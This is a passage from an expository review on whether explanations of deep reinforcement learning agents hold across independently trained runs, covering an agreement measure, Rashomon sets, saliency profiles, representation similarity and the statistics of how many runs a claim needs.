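The last step uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far several probability distributions differ from one another. It is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies. A greedy agent puts all its probability on one action, so its own entropy is 0 and only the entropy of the average remains. If $p_a$ is the share of the $N$ agents that take action $a$, then

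$$R = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 N}, \qquad H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a.$$

For example, if six of ten agents go left in a state and four go right, then $H = -0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.97$. Since $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$, R is $1 - 0.97/3.32$, or about 0.71.

Two agents picked at random from these ten take the same action less than half the time, so the agreement is weaker than it sounds. The table gives R for several other splits.

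| How ten agents divide between actions | R | Chance that two of them agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 9, 1 | 0.86 | 80% |
| 6, 4 | 0.71 | 47% |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.65 | 49% |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.41 | 18% |
| 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.36 | 18% |

R reaches 0 only if all ten agents take different actions, which requires at least ten actions. With four actions, the most even split is 3, 3, 2 and 2, so R can't fall below about 0.41. Ten agents choosing among four actions at random would average about 0.47. R also depends on the number of agents, so values from studies with different numbers of agents are not comparable. Two agents that disagree have an R of 0, while ten agents split five against five have an R of 0.70.

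For agents that sample their actions from learned probabilities, such as PPO agents, Avery and colleagues draw one action from each agent, compute R from the ten draws, and average over 30 repetitions. R then reflects both disagreement between agents and the randomness within each one. Even ten identical copies of a policy that goes left 60 per cent of the time and right 40 per cent would score only about 0.73 on average. The values for PPO and A2C below are therefore lower than they would be for greedy agents that were equally alike.

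### Eight algorithms in three games

Avery and colleagues applied this to eight algorithms in the Toybox versions of Space Invaders, Amidar and Breakout. They wrote 88 alterations for Space Invaders, including removing any one of 36 enemies, removing a row or column of them, shifting the shelters, and starting the player in a different place. Another turned the pictures of the shelters upside down without changing the protection they gave. The 70 alterations for Amidar mostly added or removed a piece of passage, and the 39 for Breakout changed the paddle or removed bricks. They tried to choose changes that would let a human player carry on easily.

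These are the average values of R after 10 million frames of training. VQN and VSARSA are plain versions of Q-learning and SARSA with a neural network.

| Algorithm | Space Invaders, unaltered | Space Invaders, altered | Amidar, unaltered | Amidar, altered | Breakout, unaltered | Breakout, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Double DQN | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
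| C51 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Rainbow | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| VQN | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| VSARSA | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A2C | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| PPO | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

High game scores did not come with a high R. Avery and colleagues describe the Space Invaders DQN agents as competent and diverse, and the agents' R averaged 0.36 in altered states. Ten agents get that value when they split 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 across five actions. The agents must have had more than four actions available, because the lowest possible R with four is 0.41. If they had the six actions of the standard Atari version, which counts moving while shooting as a separate action, ten random choices would average about 0.35, so the agents agreed hardly more than chance in altered states.

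Rainbow is the paper's example of agents that are both competent and similar. This is fair for Space Invaders, but the evidence is narrow. Rainbow and C51 both scored 0.51 in unaltered states, and Rainbow was ahead only in altered states. Even its 0.64 corresponds roughly to a split of 7, 2 and 1. In Amidar, Rainbow had the best game score with an altered-state R of 0.37. In Breakout, it had the lowest altered-state R of the eight algorithms, barely above the 0.47 expected from random choices among four actions.

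A high R is informative only when the agent also scores well, because the highest values belong to weak agents. VSARSA reached 1.00 in Breakout by 3 million frames and stayed there, but its score was poor. DQN, Double DQN and C51 also had values of at least 0.99 in all three games after 50,000 frames, when they had learned almost nothing. Avery and colleagues found that these agents were repeating one default action. Ten networks with different random weights are unlikely to settle on the same action by chance, so the default probably came from the software, for example from a rule that breaks ties by choosing the first action on the list.

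Avery and colleagues write that R for DQN-based agents typically starts high, drops quickly and then slowly recovers as the agents find similar strategies. The averages support the drop better than the recovery. In altered states of Space Invaders, R for C51 rose from 0.34 at 3 million frames to 0.47 at 10 million, but R for DQN rose from 0.33 to 0.45 and then fell to 0.36. In Amidar, R for DQN fell from 0.79 to 0.58. Ten million frames is also short by Atari standards, and longer training might raise or lower the agents' agreement.

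In Amidar, the DQN agents also agreed much more on altered boards (0.58) than on ordinary ones (0.33), though one would expect them to agree less in unfamiliar situations. Perhaps the alterations pushed all ten networks back toward a common default, in which case the extra agreement is little evidence of what they learned. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

### How much of the disagreement matters?

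R counts every difference in action equally, including differences that don't matter. If an enemy shot is far away, moving left and staying put may be equally good, so five of ten agents with the same strategy could move left while the other five stay put. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that agents might carry out one high-level strategy through different low-level moves, but they consider this implausible and leave it for later work.

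It seems more plausible than they allow. The policy churn experiments showed that an agent's greedy actions keep changing even after its score has stopped improving. Two neighbouring checkpoints of one run would therefore not agree perfectly either, though we wouldn't say they have different strategies. Computing R across such checkpoints would give a baseline for this harmless variation. Weighting each state by the gap between its best and second-best Q-values would also help, if those estimates were reasonably accurate.

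The choice of states also affects the result. The states come from games played by one extra agent, so the other ten may rarely visit some of them. Each algorithm has its own extra agent, so Rainbow and VQN were tested on different sets of 30 states. A weak agent that loses early supplies a narrower set, on which agreement may be easier.

### Why low agreement limits counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation accounts for an action by describing what the agent would have done if something had been different. Avery and colleagues developed R mainly with such explanations in mind, because an alteration to the game provides that difference.

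Suppose nine of ten Space Invaders agents move left toward a shelter, which gives an R of 0.86. The researcher removes the shelter, and now four move left, three move right and three stay where they are, so R falls to 0.53. If she had trained only one agent, and it switched to moving right, she would report that the agent goes left because of the shelter and would otherwise go right. Her account would be correct for that agent, but it would fit at most three of the ten. For the four that still go left, removing the shelter may have made no difference.

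An alteration is likely to have the same effect in another training run only if agreement is high both before and after it. If ten agents disagree before the alteration and all go right afterwards, the alteration changed the behaviour of some and not of others, so a high R in the altered state isn't enough to support the explanation.

For C51 in Space Invaders, R was clearly higher for some alterations than for others across many states. An explanation that uses an alteration with a higher R is more likely to hold for a retrained agent, so a researcher can consider R when choosing counterfactuals. However, R does not show whether agents that respond alike do so because of the same features.

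### Identical behaviour with different feature rankings

The statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many different models can fit the same data equally well but imply that different variables matter. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) use a stricter definition for agents, under which two policies show the effect if they trained on the same data and behave identically on a task but differ internally by some chosen measure. A Rashomon set is a set of policies in which every pair meets this definition.

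Their environment is a small taxi simulation. The taxi picks up and delivers passengers, and it fails if it runs out of fuel before finishing five jobs. The state is ten numbers: two coordinates each for the taxi, the passenger and the destination, the fuel, the number of jobs done, whether a passenger is on board, and whether the task is over. The first job is always the same, and later ones are random.

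Gross and colleagues used a program called Storm to compute an optimal policy, then trained 100 neural network agents to imitate its action in every state. All the agents trained on the same examples, and only the seed differed.

Watching the agents drive could not establish that they behave identically, because the jobs are random and a difference might never come up. The researchers instead used a program that starts from the initial state, gets the policy's action, and follows every outcome with a probability above zero. It repeats this until no new states appear. This produces a complete map of what the policy can do on the task, with exact probabilities. Two policies with the same map cannot be distinguished by their behaviour on the task.

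Of the 100 policies, 82 had the same map and were certain to complete all five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine groups, and none of these policies was certain to complete all five.

Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten features for each of the 82 policies by the size of the network's gradients, averaged over the states, and the rankings differed. The published table lists only policies that share a ranking with at least one other policy. It has 21 policies and nine rankings. If the table is complete, the other 61 policies each had a unique ranking, so there were 70 rankings for the same behaviour.

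The 21 listed policies differ less than this number suggests. In all of them, the task-over flag ranks first and the passenger-on-board flag fifth, with fuel and the taxi's two coordinates between them in some order. An explanation that named the five most important features without ranking them would be the same for every policy in the table. The order may also depend on tiny differences in the scores, which a ranking does not show.

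The measure is open to question because a gradient describes the effect of changing a feature by one unit, which is the whole range of a yes-or-no flag but only a small part of the range for fuel. That could be why a flag ranks first, even though it seems unlikely to be useful to a taxi that is still driving.

### When identical policies stop being identical

The internal differences matter in practice mainly if the policies also behave differently. Gross and colleagues tested five policies from the set on more jobs than they had trained for. The table shows the probability of finishing all the jobs.

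| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With seven jobs, policy 2 always succeeds and policy 3 always fails, although no test on the original task could have told them apart. The count of completed jobs is probably part of the reason. It never exceeds five on the original task, so training didn't determine how a network should respond to a count of six.

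The five policies also failed differently. Gross and colleagues built a looser policy that allows any action chosen by at least one of the five. A program that searched through these actions could still complete ten jobs with certainty, so the right actions were spread across the five policies, even where each failed alone.

The experiment has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the policies diverged because they relied on different features. Policies with identical rankings, such as 5, 15 and 50 in the ranking table, could serve as one. If they diverged just as much at seven jobs, the rankings would not capture whatever caused the divergence. Gross and colleagues leave the link between feature rankings and particular changes in the task to future work.

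The taxi experiment shows that the Rashomon effect exists for agents that act over many steps. A more basic limit is that it does not show how common the effect is among Q-networks. The taxi networks imitated one expert on one shared dataset, so most of them unsurprisingly behaved identically. A Q-learning agent collects its own data, and none of the competent agents in Avery and colleagues' study came close to full agreement, so exactly identical behaviour may be rare among Q-networks. Gross and colleagues suggest using offline reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. This would be a natural way to test how common the effect is for DQN.

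Outside reinforcement learning, models in a Rashomon set often assign conflicting attributions, and a counterfactual that works for one model often fails for another, according to the review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). Gross and colleagues also cite work in which models that predicted a self-driving car's next action with similar accuracy gave clearly different explanations of the same predictions.

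A single training run can be misleading even when its result is statistically significant. In *Why2Speak* (2026), researchers trained a policy three times under the same objective and measured its "behavioural dependence" by comparing each run with its own perturbed controls. The values were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant within its run. A researcher with only the second agent would therefore have reported a significant effect with the opposite sign from the other two. These reinforcement learning agents were not value-based, but the problem does not seem specific to their type.

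### Attributions in ten separately trained DQN agents

Few studies have tested this directly on DQN, and most saliency studies examine a single trained agent. The main exception is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025). They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, and compared what the agents' outputs depended on.

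They couldn't usefully compare 40 heat maps pixel by pixel, so they added up the saliency within each object. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and passes the score back layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs to each unit while keeping the total the same. For an object $o$, such as the ball, the score is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_x \sum_k w_k(x)\, r_k(o,x).$$

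Here $x$ runs over 50 fixed screens and $k$ over the units in the last hidden layer that carry at least 90 per cent of the relevance. The weight $w_k(x)$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, and $r_k(o,x)$ is the relevance of the object's pixels to that unit. This gives each agent a profile with one number per object.

In Breakout, the bricks and the displayed score at first took up a shrinking share of the profile under all four algorithms, while the share of the ball and paddle rose. Later, the bricks' share climbed back to about 60 per cent in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 20 per cent in A2C and PPO agents.

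Beylier and colleagues tested whether agents trained with the same algorithm had similar profiles. For each game, they measured the distance between every pair of the 40 agents and ranked the 780 distances. They then compared the average rank of pairs with different algorithms to that of pairs with the same algorithm. The resulting statistic is 1 if every same-algorithm pair is closer than every mixed pair, and about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference. It was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The main pattern also appeared with three other saliency methods.

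They also checked the Breakout result with an intervention. When they changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward during training, while A2C and PPO agents performed about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the displayed score had no measurable effect on any of the agents. They tested ten agents per algorithm, so the claim that DQN agents trained this way depend on the look of the bricks is much better supported than most claims from saliency maps.

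The claim is still about one training procedure. Beylier and colleagues count the settings as part of the algorithm. They trace some of the reliance on bricks to the replay buffer, so a DQN agent with a smaller buffer might have a different profile.

The statistic is also limited because it shows only that DQN agents are closer to each other than to agents of other kinds, not that they are close in absolute terms. If value-based and policy-gradient agents are very far apart, ten rather different DQN agents can still look like a tight group. Each profile also averages over 50 screens and a handful of objects, so two agents with the same profile may have quite different saliency maps on a particular screen. It remains open whether ten DQN agents would share a response to something as specific as a Breakout tunnel, which Atrey and colleagues examined in a single A2C agent.

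In a larger experiment, the same team trained 50 A2C agents on each of two versions of two-ball Pong. In one version only the first ball brought reward, and in the other both did. The profiles separated almost perfectly by version, with a statistic of 0.97. In a behavioural test of 20 agents per version, the agents most often went for the ball with the larger share of their profile. So at the level of whole objects, attributions can repeat across many runs and predict behaviour.

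These findings are compatible with the low values of R. Agents with a shared profile have outputs that depend on the same objects to a similar degree, but they can still move differently when the ball is in a given place. The DQN agents in Beylier and colleagues' study may well have disagreed about individual moves, as those in Avery and colleagues' study did, though nobody has measured both profiles and moves in the same agents. The taxi policies, by contrast, made the same moves but had different rankings. In both cases, a coarse explanation was more consistent across runs than a detailed one.

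The screens an agent visits may also show which algorithm trained it. Such and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify, from a single frame, which of seven algorithms had trained the agent playing. The classifiers' average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 depending on the game. However, the researchers appear to have tested the classifiers on other frames from the same agents, so a classifier could score well by recognising individual agents. Testing on agents from separate training runs would show whether the classifiers can recognise the algorithm itself.

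### Do separate runs learn the same representation?

Hidden layers are harder to compare than attributions. Such and colleagues noted that every run learns its own representation, and that it was unclear how to plot the hidden layers of several runs on a common map. They mapped the game console's memory instead, because its 1,024 bits mean the same thing in every run. This map compares where agents go in the game, but not how their networks represent it.

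Methods that compare pairs of states, like the representational similarity analysis used on DQN and PPO, get around the problem. A close relative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' similarity tables in a single number. After centring, so that rows and columns average zero, the two tables $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ give

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \bar K_{ij} \bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

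The result is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, applied this to agents that contain several Q-networks. Such an agent averages the networks' estimates or takes the lowest to reduce overestimation, which only helps if the networks make different errors. Sheikh and Bölöni trained agents with two networks on three small games, with five seeds each, and found that the output layers ended up more than 96 per cent similar in almost every case. In one run on the game Catcher, the agent's returns were lowest at the checkpoints where its two networks were most alike.

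This is weak evidence that Q-networks with different initial weights end up with the same representation, because the two networks had nearly everything else in common. They drew their batches from one replay buffer and trained toward targets computed from both of them, and the agent chose its actions from their combined estimates. The 96 per cent also refers to the output layer, which holds the Q-values. Two networks trained toward the same targets ought to agree there, even though their hidden features could differ.

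Networks from separate training runs share neither data nor targets. Sheikh and Bölöni had five seeds for every setting, so they could have compared networks across runs, but they report only comparisons within a run. Their result is best read as describing networks that share data and targets, and networks from separate runs will probably agree less.

Superposition gives a theoretical reason to expect this. When a network stores features in superposition, overlapping features interfere with one another if they occur together. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent's own actions determine which features occur together in its data. If two features rarely occur together under the current policy, letting them overlap causes little interference. A different policy might make them occur together often, and the agent would then evaluate that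 policy using a representation in which they interfere. This alone can make a better policy look worse, so the agent keeps its current one. In the paper's experiments, different initial preferences led to different patterns of interference and different later choices.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, work out what this implies for agreement between seeds. In their example, an agent chooses between two branches and must store three features in two dimensions. Which features end up sharing a direction depends on the branch the agent settles on, and that depends on which side of a tipping point its initial policy lies. If a run starts below the tipping point with probability $q$, two independent runs end with the same arrangement with probability

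$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

This is 50 per cent when $q = 0.5$ and 58 per cent when $q = 0.3$. It passes 80 per cent only if nearly nine runs in ten start on the same side. Agreement between representations would then mostly reflect whether the runs had reached the same policy.

This is a deduction from a toy model that assumes the representation always fits the current policy perfectly. In the supporting experiments, the researchers gave PPO agents a deliberately narrow hidden layer and set the agents' initial preferences. A DQN agent with 512 units may have much less need for overlapping features.

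Shi and colleagues also stress that agreement depends on how strictly one defines it. Two networks can place the same states next to each other but at different distances. Suppose one network puts three states at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and another puts them at 1, 4 and 9. The order of closeness to the fourth state is the same in both, so a test based on neighbours would show full agreement, while CKA could show a difference. A finding that two agents "share a representation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

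No published study seems to have compared the hidden layers of many independently trained, equally skilled DQN agents on the same screens. Varying the replay buffer in such a comparison would be particularly interesting, because in Shi and colleagues' example, enough replay of the right kind can bring every run to the better branch, after which their representations agree. DQN already trains from a replay buffer, but it is unknown whether the buffer makes separate runs more alike internally.

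## How many training runs does a claim need?

A claim about one trained agent needs only the training run that produced that agent, but a claim about the training procedure needs evidence from several runs.

### Claims that one agent can support

If a company deploys one agent, its engineers need to know what that agent will do. More episodes, screens and interventions on the same network would help them find out, but training a second network wouldn't. One agent is also enough to show that something can happen, or to refute a claim that it never does.

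VPT is a Minecraft agent with 250 million weights. Its developers trained it to imitate 70,000 hours of human play, then used reinforcement learning for more than 230,000 hours of game time. It outputs action probabilities, so it is not value-based. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) placed a villager in brown clothes under some tree leaves and kept it from moving. In about 30 per cent of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, apparently because it mistook the villager for a tree trunk.

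Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat". They ask whether their findings would hold even for another checkpoint of VPT, and they think retrained copies could well treat the villager differently. They argue that studying one agent is still useful because it shows that existing techniques can reveal something about a large agent that plays from images, and because it suggests ideas to test on others. VPT itself also matters because other researchers have built agents on it. One is STEVE-1, which Jucys and colleagues easily got to chop up village houses. That suggests the fault may be common, but STEVE-1 started from VPT, so it isn't an independent second run.

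Claims about one agent can still need a lot of data. When researchers gave VPT enough logs to make a crafting table, it picked them up, dropped them and went to chop trees. They saw this on the first try, then needed more than 500 episodes to see it again.

### Why more episodes don't add runs

Suppose a researcher wants the average score of the agents that a training procedure produces. She trains $n$ agents and lets each play $m$ games. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between agents and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between games played by the same agent, the variance of her average is

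$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}.$$

Playing more games shrinks only the second term. With $\sigma_b = 10$ and $\sigma_w = 50$, the standard errors are:

| Runs | Games per run | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.5 |

Playing a hundred times as many games with the same agent barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 100 games over ten agents nearly halves it. She also can't estimate $\sigma_b$ from a single run. If she computed the standard error from her 10,000 games alone, she would get 0.5 instead of the correct 10. The same applies to explanations, because ten thousand saliency maps of one network are still one observation of the training procedure.

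More training runs aren't always the right remedy, though. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separated the effects of training seeds, test maps and chance during evaluation, and found that one common summary, the "acquisition verdict", was mostly evaluation noise. Running more evaluation episodes would reduce that noise.

The runs must also be independent, so everything random in the training procedure has to vary between them. If all the runs start from the same weights, agreement between them supports only a claim about training from those weights.

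### An effect that changed sign

*Why2Speak*, the language-model study in which an effect changed sign between seeds, shows what goes wrong when researchers treat test items as a substitute for training runs. The study examined whether the reasoning that Qwen3-8B writes before it answers influences its decision to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent.

If the content of the first half of the reasoning matters, replacing all the reasoning with neutral filler should change more decisions than cutting it off halfway. Before any reinforcement learning, filler changed 40.3 per cent of decisions and the cut changed 27.7 per cent, a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

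Next they trained the model with two different rewards, three times each:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Correct decisions, plus a bonus if the decision depended on the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The gap of −0.070 had a p-value of 0.0015, but the test compared decisions on individual conversations, so the p-value is about whether this network would show a similar gap on other conversations. For whether another training run would show one, the sample size is three. Treating each run as one observation, a 95 per cent interval for the mean of the first row goes from about −0.20 to +0.26.

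The two means differ by 0.056, about one standard error. If the researchers had trained once with each reward, the bonus would have come out ahead in six of the nine possible pairings, behind in two and tied in one. They decline to rank the rewards and recommend treating the run as the unit of inference. All six runs also started from the same pretrained model, so even a consistent result would have applied only to that starting point.

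The researchers did rely on a single run for a different kind of claim, one meant only to show that an outcome is possible. In a run that penalized the model for staying silent at the wrong moment, the share of missed opportunities fell from 0.579 before training to 0.158, and the model still wrote out its reasoning every time. One run is enough to show that this can happen.

### What it means when every run agrees

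Suppose a feature appears in a share $p$ of all the agents that a procedure could produce. The chance that $n$ independent runs all show it is $p^n$. If they do all show it, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on $p$ is the value at which this result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The last column of the table gives the corresponding exact bound when one run fails to show the feature.

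| Runs | Lower bound if all show the feature | Lower bound if all but one do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 30 | 90% | 85% |

If one trained agent has a feature, we still can't rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that 19 out of 20 retrained agents would lack it. Five runs, a common number in deep reinforcement learning, only just support the claim that most agents have the feature, even if it appears in all five. Showing that at least 95 per cent of agents have it takes 59 runs without a single failure.

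The bound isn't an estimate, and a feature found in one agent may well occur in all of them. Sometimes the task itself gives us reason to think so. An agent that plays Pong well from pixels must make some use of the ball's position, and few people would ask for 59 runs to prove it. That argument fails for anything good agents could do in different ways, such as hiding under a particular shelter, and most of the interesting explanations involve behavior like this.

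The calculation assumes that the researcher decided beforehand what counts as showing the feature and counted every run. If she leaves out agents that never learned the game, which is often sensible, the bound applies only to agents that learned it.

The same reasoning applies to behaviour. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports an interval for the chance that a new seed would reach the second phase of a task in most episodes. When all 50 seeds did so, the interval was 92.9 to 100 per cent. The formula above gives a slightly higher lower bound for 50 runs, 94.2 per cent, because the paper's interval is two-sided.

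### Averages and intervals

Many findings are amounts, such as how much of an agent's attribution falls on the ball. The usual advice on averaging over runs comes from work on game scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms, all built on Rainbow, 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. Each agent learned from only two to three hours of play. The team then drew smaller sets of runs from the 100 to see how much chance alone could change the published averages.

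The usual summary of performance, the median score over games, took 50 to 100 runs to estimate reliably. Even with 100 runs in each, two sets of runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues also looked at agents that others had trained on Atari for the full 200 million frames. C51 is reputed to be much better than DQN, but its confidence interval overlapped substantially with that of a DQN agent with a newer optimizer.

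"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the run scores and averages the rest. Take eight scores: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 12.6. The mean is 2.0, almost entirely because of the last score. The median is 0.45 and depends only on the values of the middle two scores. The interquartile mean averages 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.525. Like the median, it resists outliers, but it needs far fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

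They use a stratified bootstrap to put an interval around the interquartile mean. For each game separately (hence "stratified"), the program randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the interquartile mean of the new set and repeats the process 50,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

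With scores from 26 games, these intervals were about the right width for ten runs per game and too narrow for three. They did worse for single games. In many games, the interval for the average score contained the true value less than 95 per cent of the time, even with 30 runs. Most explanations are about one game, so a researcher interpreting an agent can't make up for few runs by pooling games.

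Dropping the extremes can also hide what an interpreter is looking for. If the ball gets 60 per cent of the attribution in eight out of ten agents and none in the other two, the interquartile mean is still 60 per cent, because it leaves out the two exceptions. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the fraction of runs above each possible value, which works better here. With ten runs, printing all ten numbers is simpler still.

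Later guidance mostly agrees. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends bootstrap intervals by default, but suggests checking whether the data are regular enough for Student's t-distribution, which gives tighter intervals when there are few runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote".

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports results from 20 training runs on each of eight tasks. Averaged over tasks, the interval narrowed from about 90 per cent with two runs to 40 with three and 22 with five, and on most tasks there was little gain beyond five. On two tasks, however, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three runs had agreed by chance and the next 17 gave different results.

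Comparing two training procedures takes more runs than describing one. For a true difference $\Delta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, the usual formula for the number of runs on each side is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning applied to already trained models, uses a standard deviation ($\sigma$) of 5 percentage points. With that $\sigma$, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 per cent significance level takes 16 runs on each side if the difference is 5 points, 44 if it is 3 points, and about 99 if it is 2 points.

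### Testing many hypotheses at once

The best of many results tends to overstate an agent's performance, just as the highest of many Q-value estimates tends to be too high. The published game scores for an algorithm called CURL were each agent's highest out of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the older algorithm DER the same way, its scores were far higher than those published for CURL.

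Clary and colleagues point out that the candidate with the highest score may just be the one whose scores vary most, a general problem that statisticians call multiple comparisons. They mention three remedies: scoring the winner again on new data, cross-validation, and the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

Interpreters face the multiple-comparisons problem on a large scale. Suppose none of the 512 units in DQN's last hidden layer is related to the ball's position. A researcher who tests each unit for a link at the 5 per cent level should still expect about 26 false discoveries. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each test to about 0.0001.

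A handful of runs can't meet a significance threshold corrected for hundreds of hypotheses. If an effect has the same sign in ten out of ten runs, the p-value from a sign test is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. That is strong evidence if only one hypothesis was tested, and it would still be significant after correcting for 25 hypotheses, but not for 512. It takes far fewer runs to search through the units in one agent, pick one hypothesis, and test it on the other runs.

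### A procedure for confirming an explanation

In practice, a researcher could work as follows:

1. **Explore one agent.** She can look at as many maps, units and game situations as she likes, since nothing counts as a test yet.
2. **Fix the test.** She writes down the hypothesis, the game states, the intervention, the result that counts as a success, the number of runs, and the score an agent needs in order to be included.
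3. **Train fresh agents.** The first agent doesn't count, because she chose the hypothesis to fit it.
4. **Run the same test on every agent.** She may not adjust the threshold or replace states after seeing the results.
5. **Report everything.** This includes the number of successes, the value for each run, and the agents that she excluded or that failed.

Suppose a researcher suspects from one DQN agent that Breakout agents value a tunnel wherever it is. She saves 50 screens with a tunnel and makes a mirrored copy of each. An agent passes if filling in the tunnel lowers its highest Q-value by at least 10 per cent in at least 40 of the 50 originals and at least 40 of the 50 copies. She trains ten new agents, and eight pass. The one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the pass rate is 49 per cent, so she can't quite claim that most agents trained this way would pass.

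She can also check whether the two failures scored as well as the others, and whether they value the tunnel only on the side where it usually opened in training. If that gives her a better hypothesis, she needs new runs to test it, because she used these ten to form it.

A threshold that a researcher chose after seeing one agent may suit other agents badly, and an agent that lowers its Q-value by 9 per cent counts as a failure. Reporting the value for each run reduces this problem, because readers can see how close each failure was to the threshold.

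### Matching explanations between networks

The tunnel test needs only the game and the Q-values, so it works on any Q-network. Claims about hidden layers are harder to carry over from one network to another, because the units don't correspond. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, notes that most circuit studies examine one model, and often just one checkpoint.

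One approach is to show both networks the same screens and pair each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it best. With thousands of candidates, some pairs will correlate well by chance, so the researcher should choose the pairs on one set of games and measure the correlation on another. She should also search every layer, because the match may be in a different one. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared small language models that differed only in their seeds. The models learned to tell the senses of ambiguous words apart in much the same way, but the layer with the most important components varied.

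A missing match may also come from the sparse autoencoder rather than the agent. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features reappear when researchers change only its seed. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be more stable. Before concluding that a second agent lacks a feature such as DuPlessie's feature 55, a researcher should therefore fit a second autoencoder to the first agent and check whether the feature reappears.

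In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks carry out the same algorithm, without pairing their features or saying what the algorithm is. Their method relies on the fact that some parts of a network play no role in a given task, so altering them gives a variant that works in the same way but has somewhat different hidden activity.

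For two networks A and B, the program makes a variant of A and measures two distances: from A to its variant, and from A to B. The distance depends on how well a linear formula can turn one network's activity into the other's, in both directions. The program then does the same starting from B, and repeats the whole process many times. If $q$ is the share of comparisons in which a network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network, the score is

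$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2q - 1|.$$

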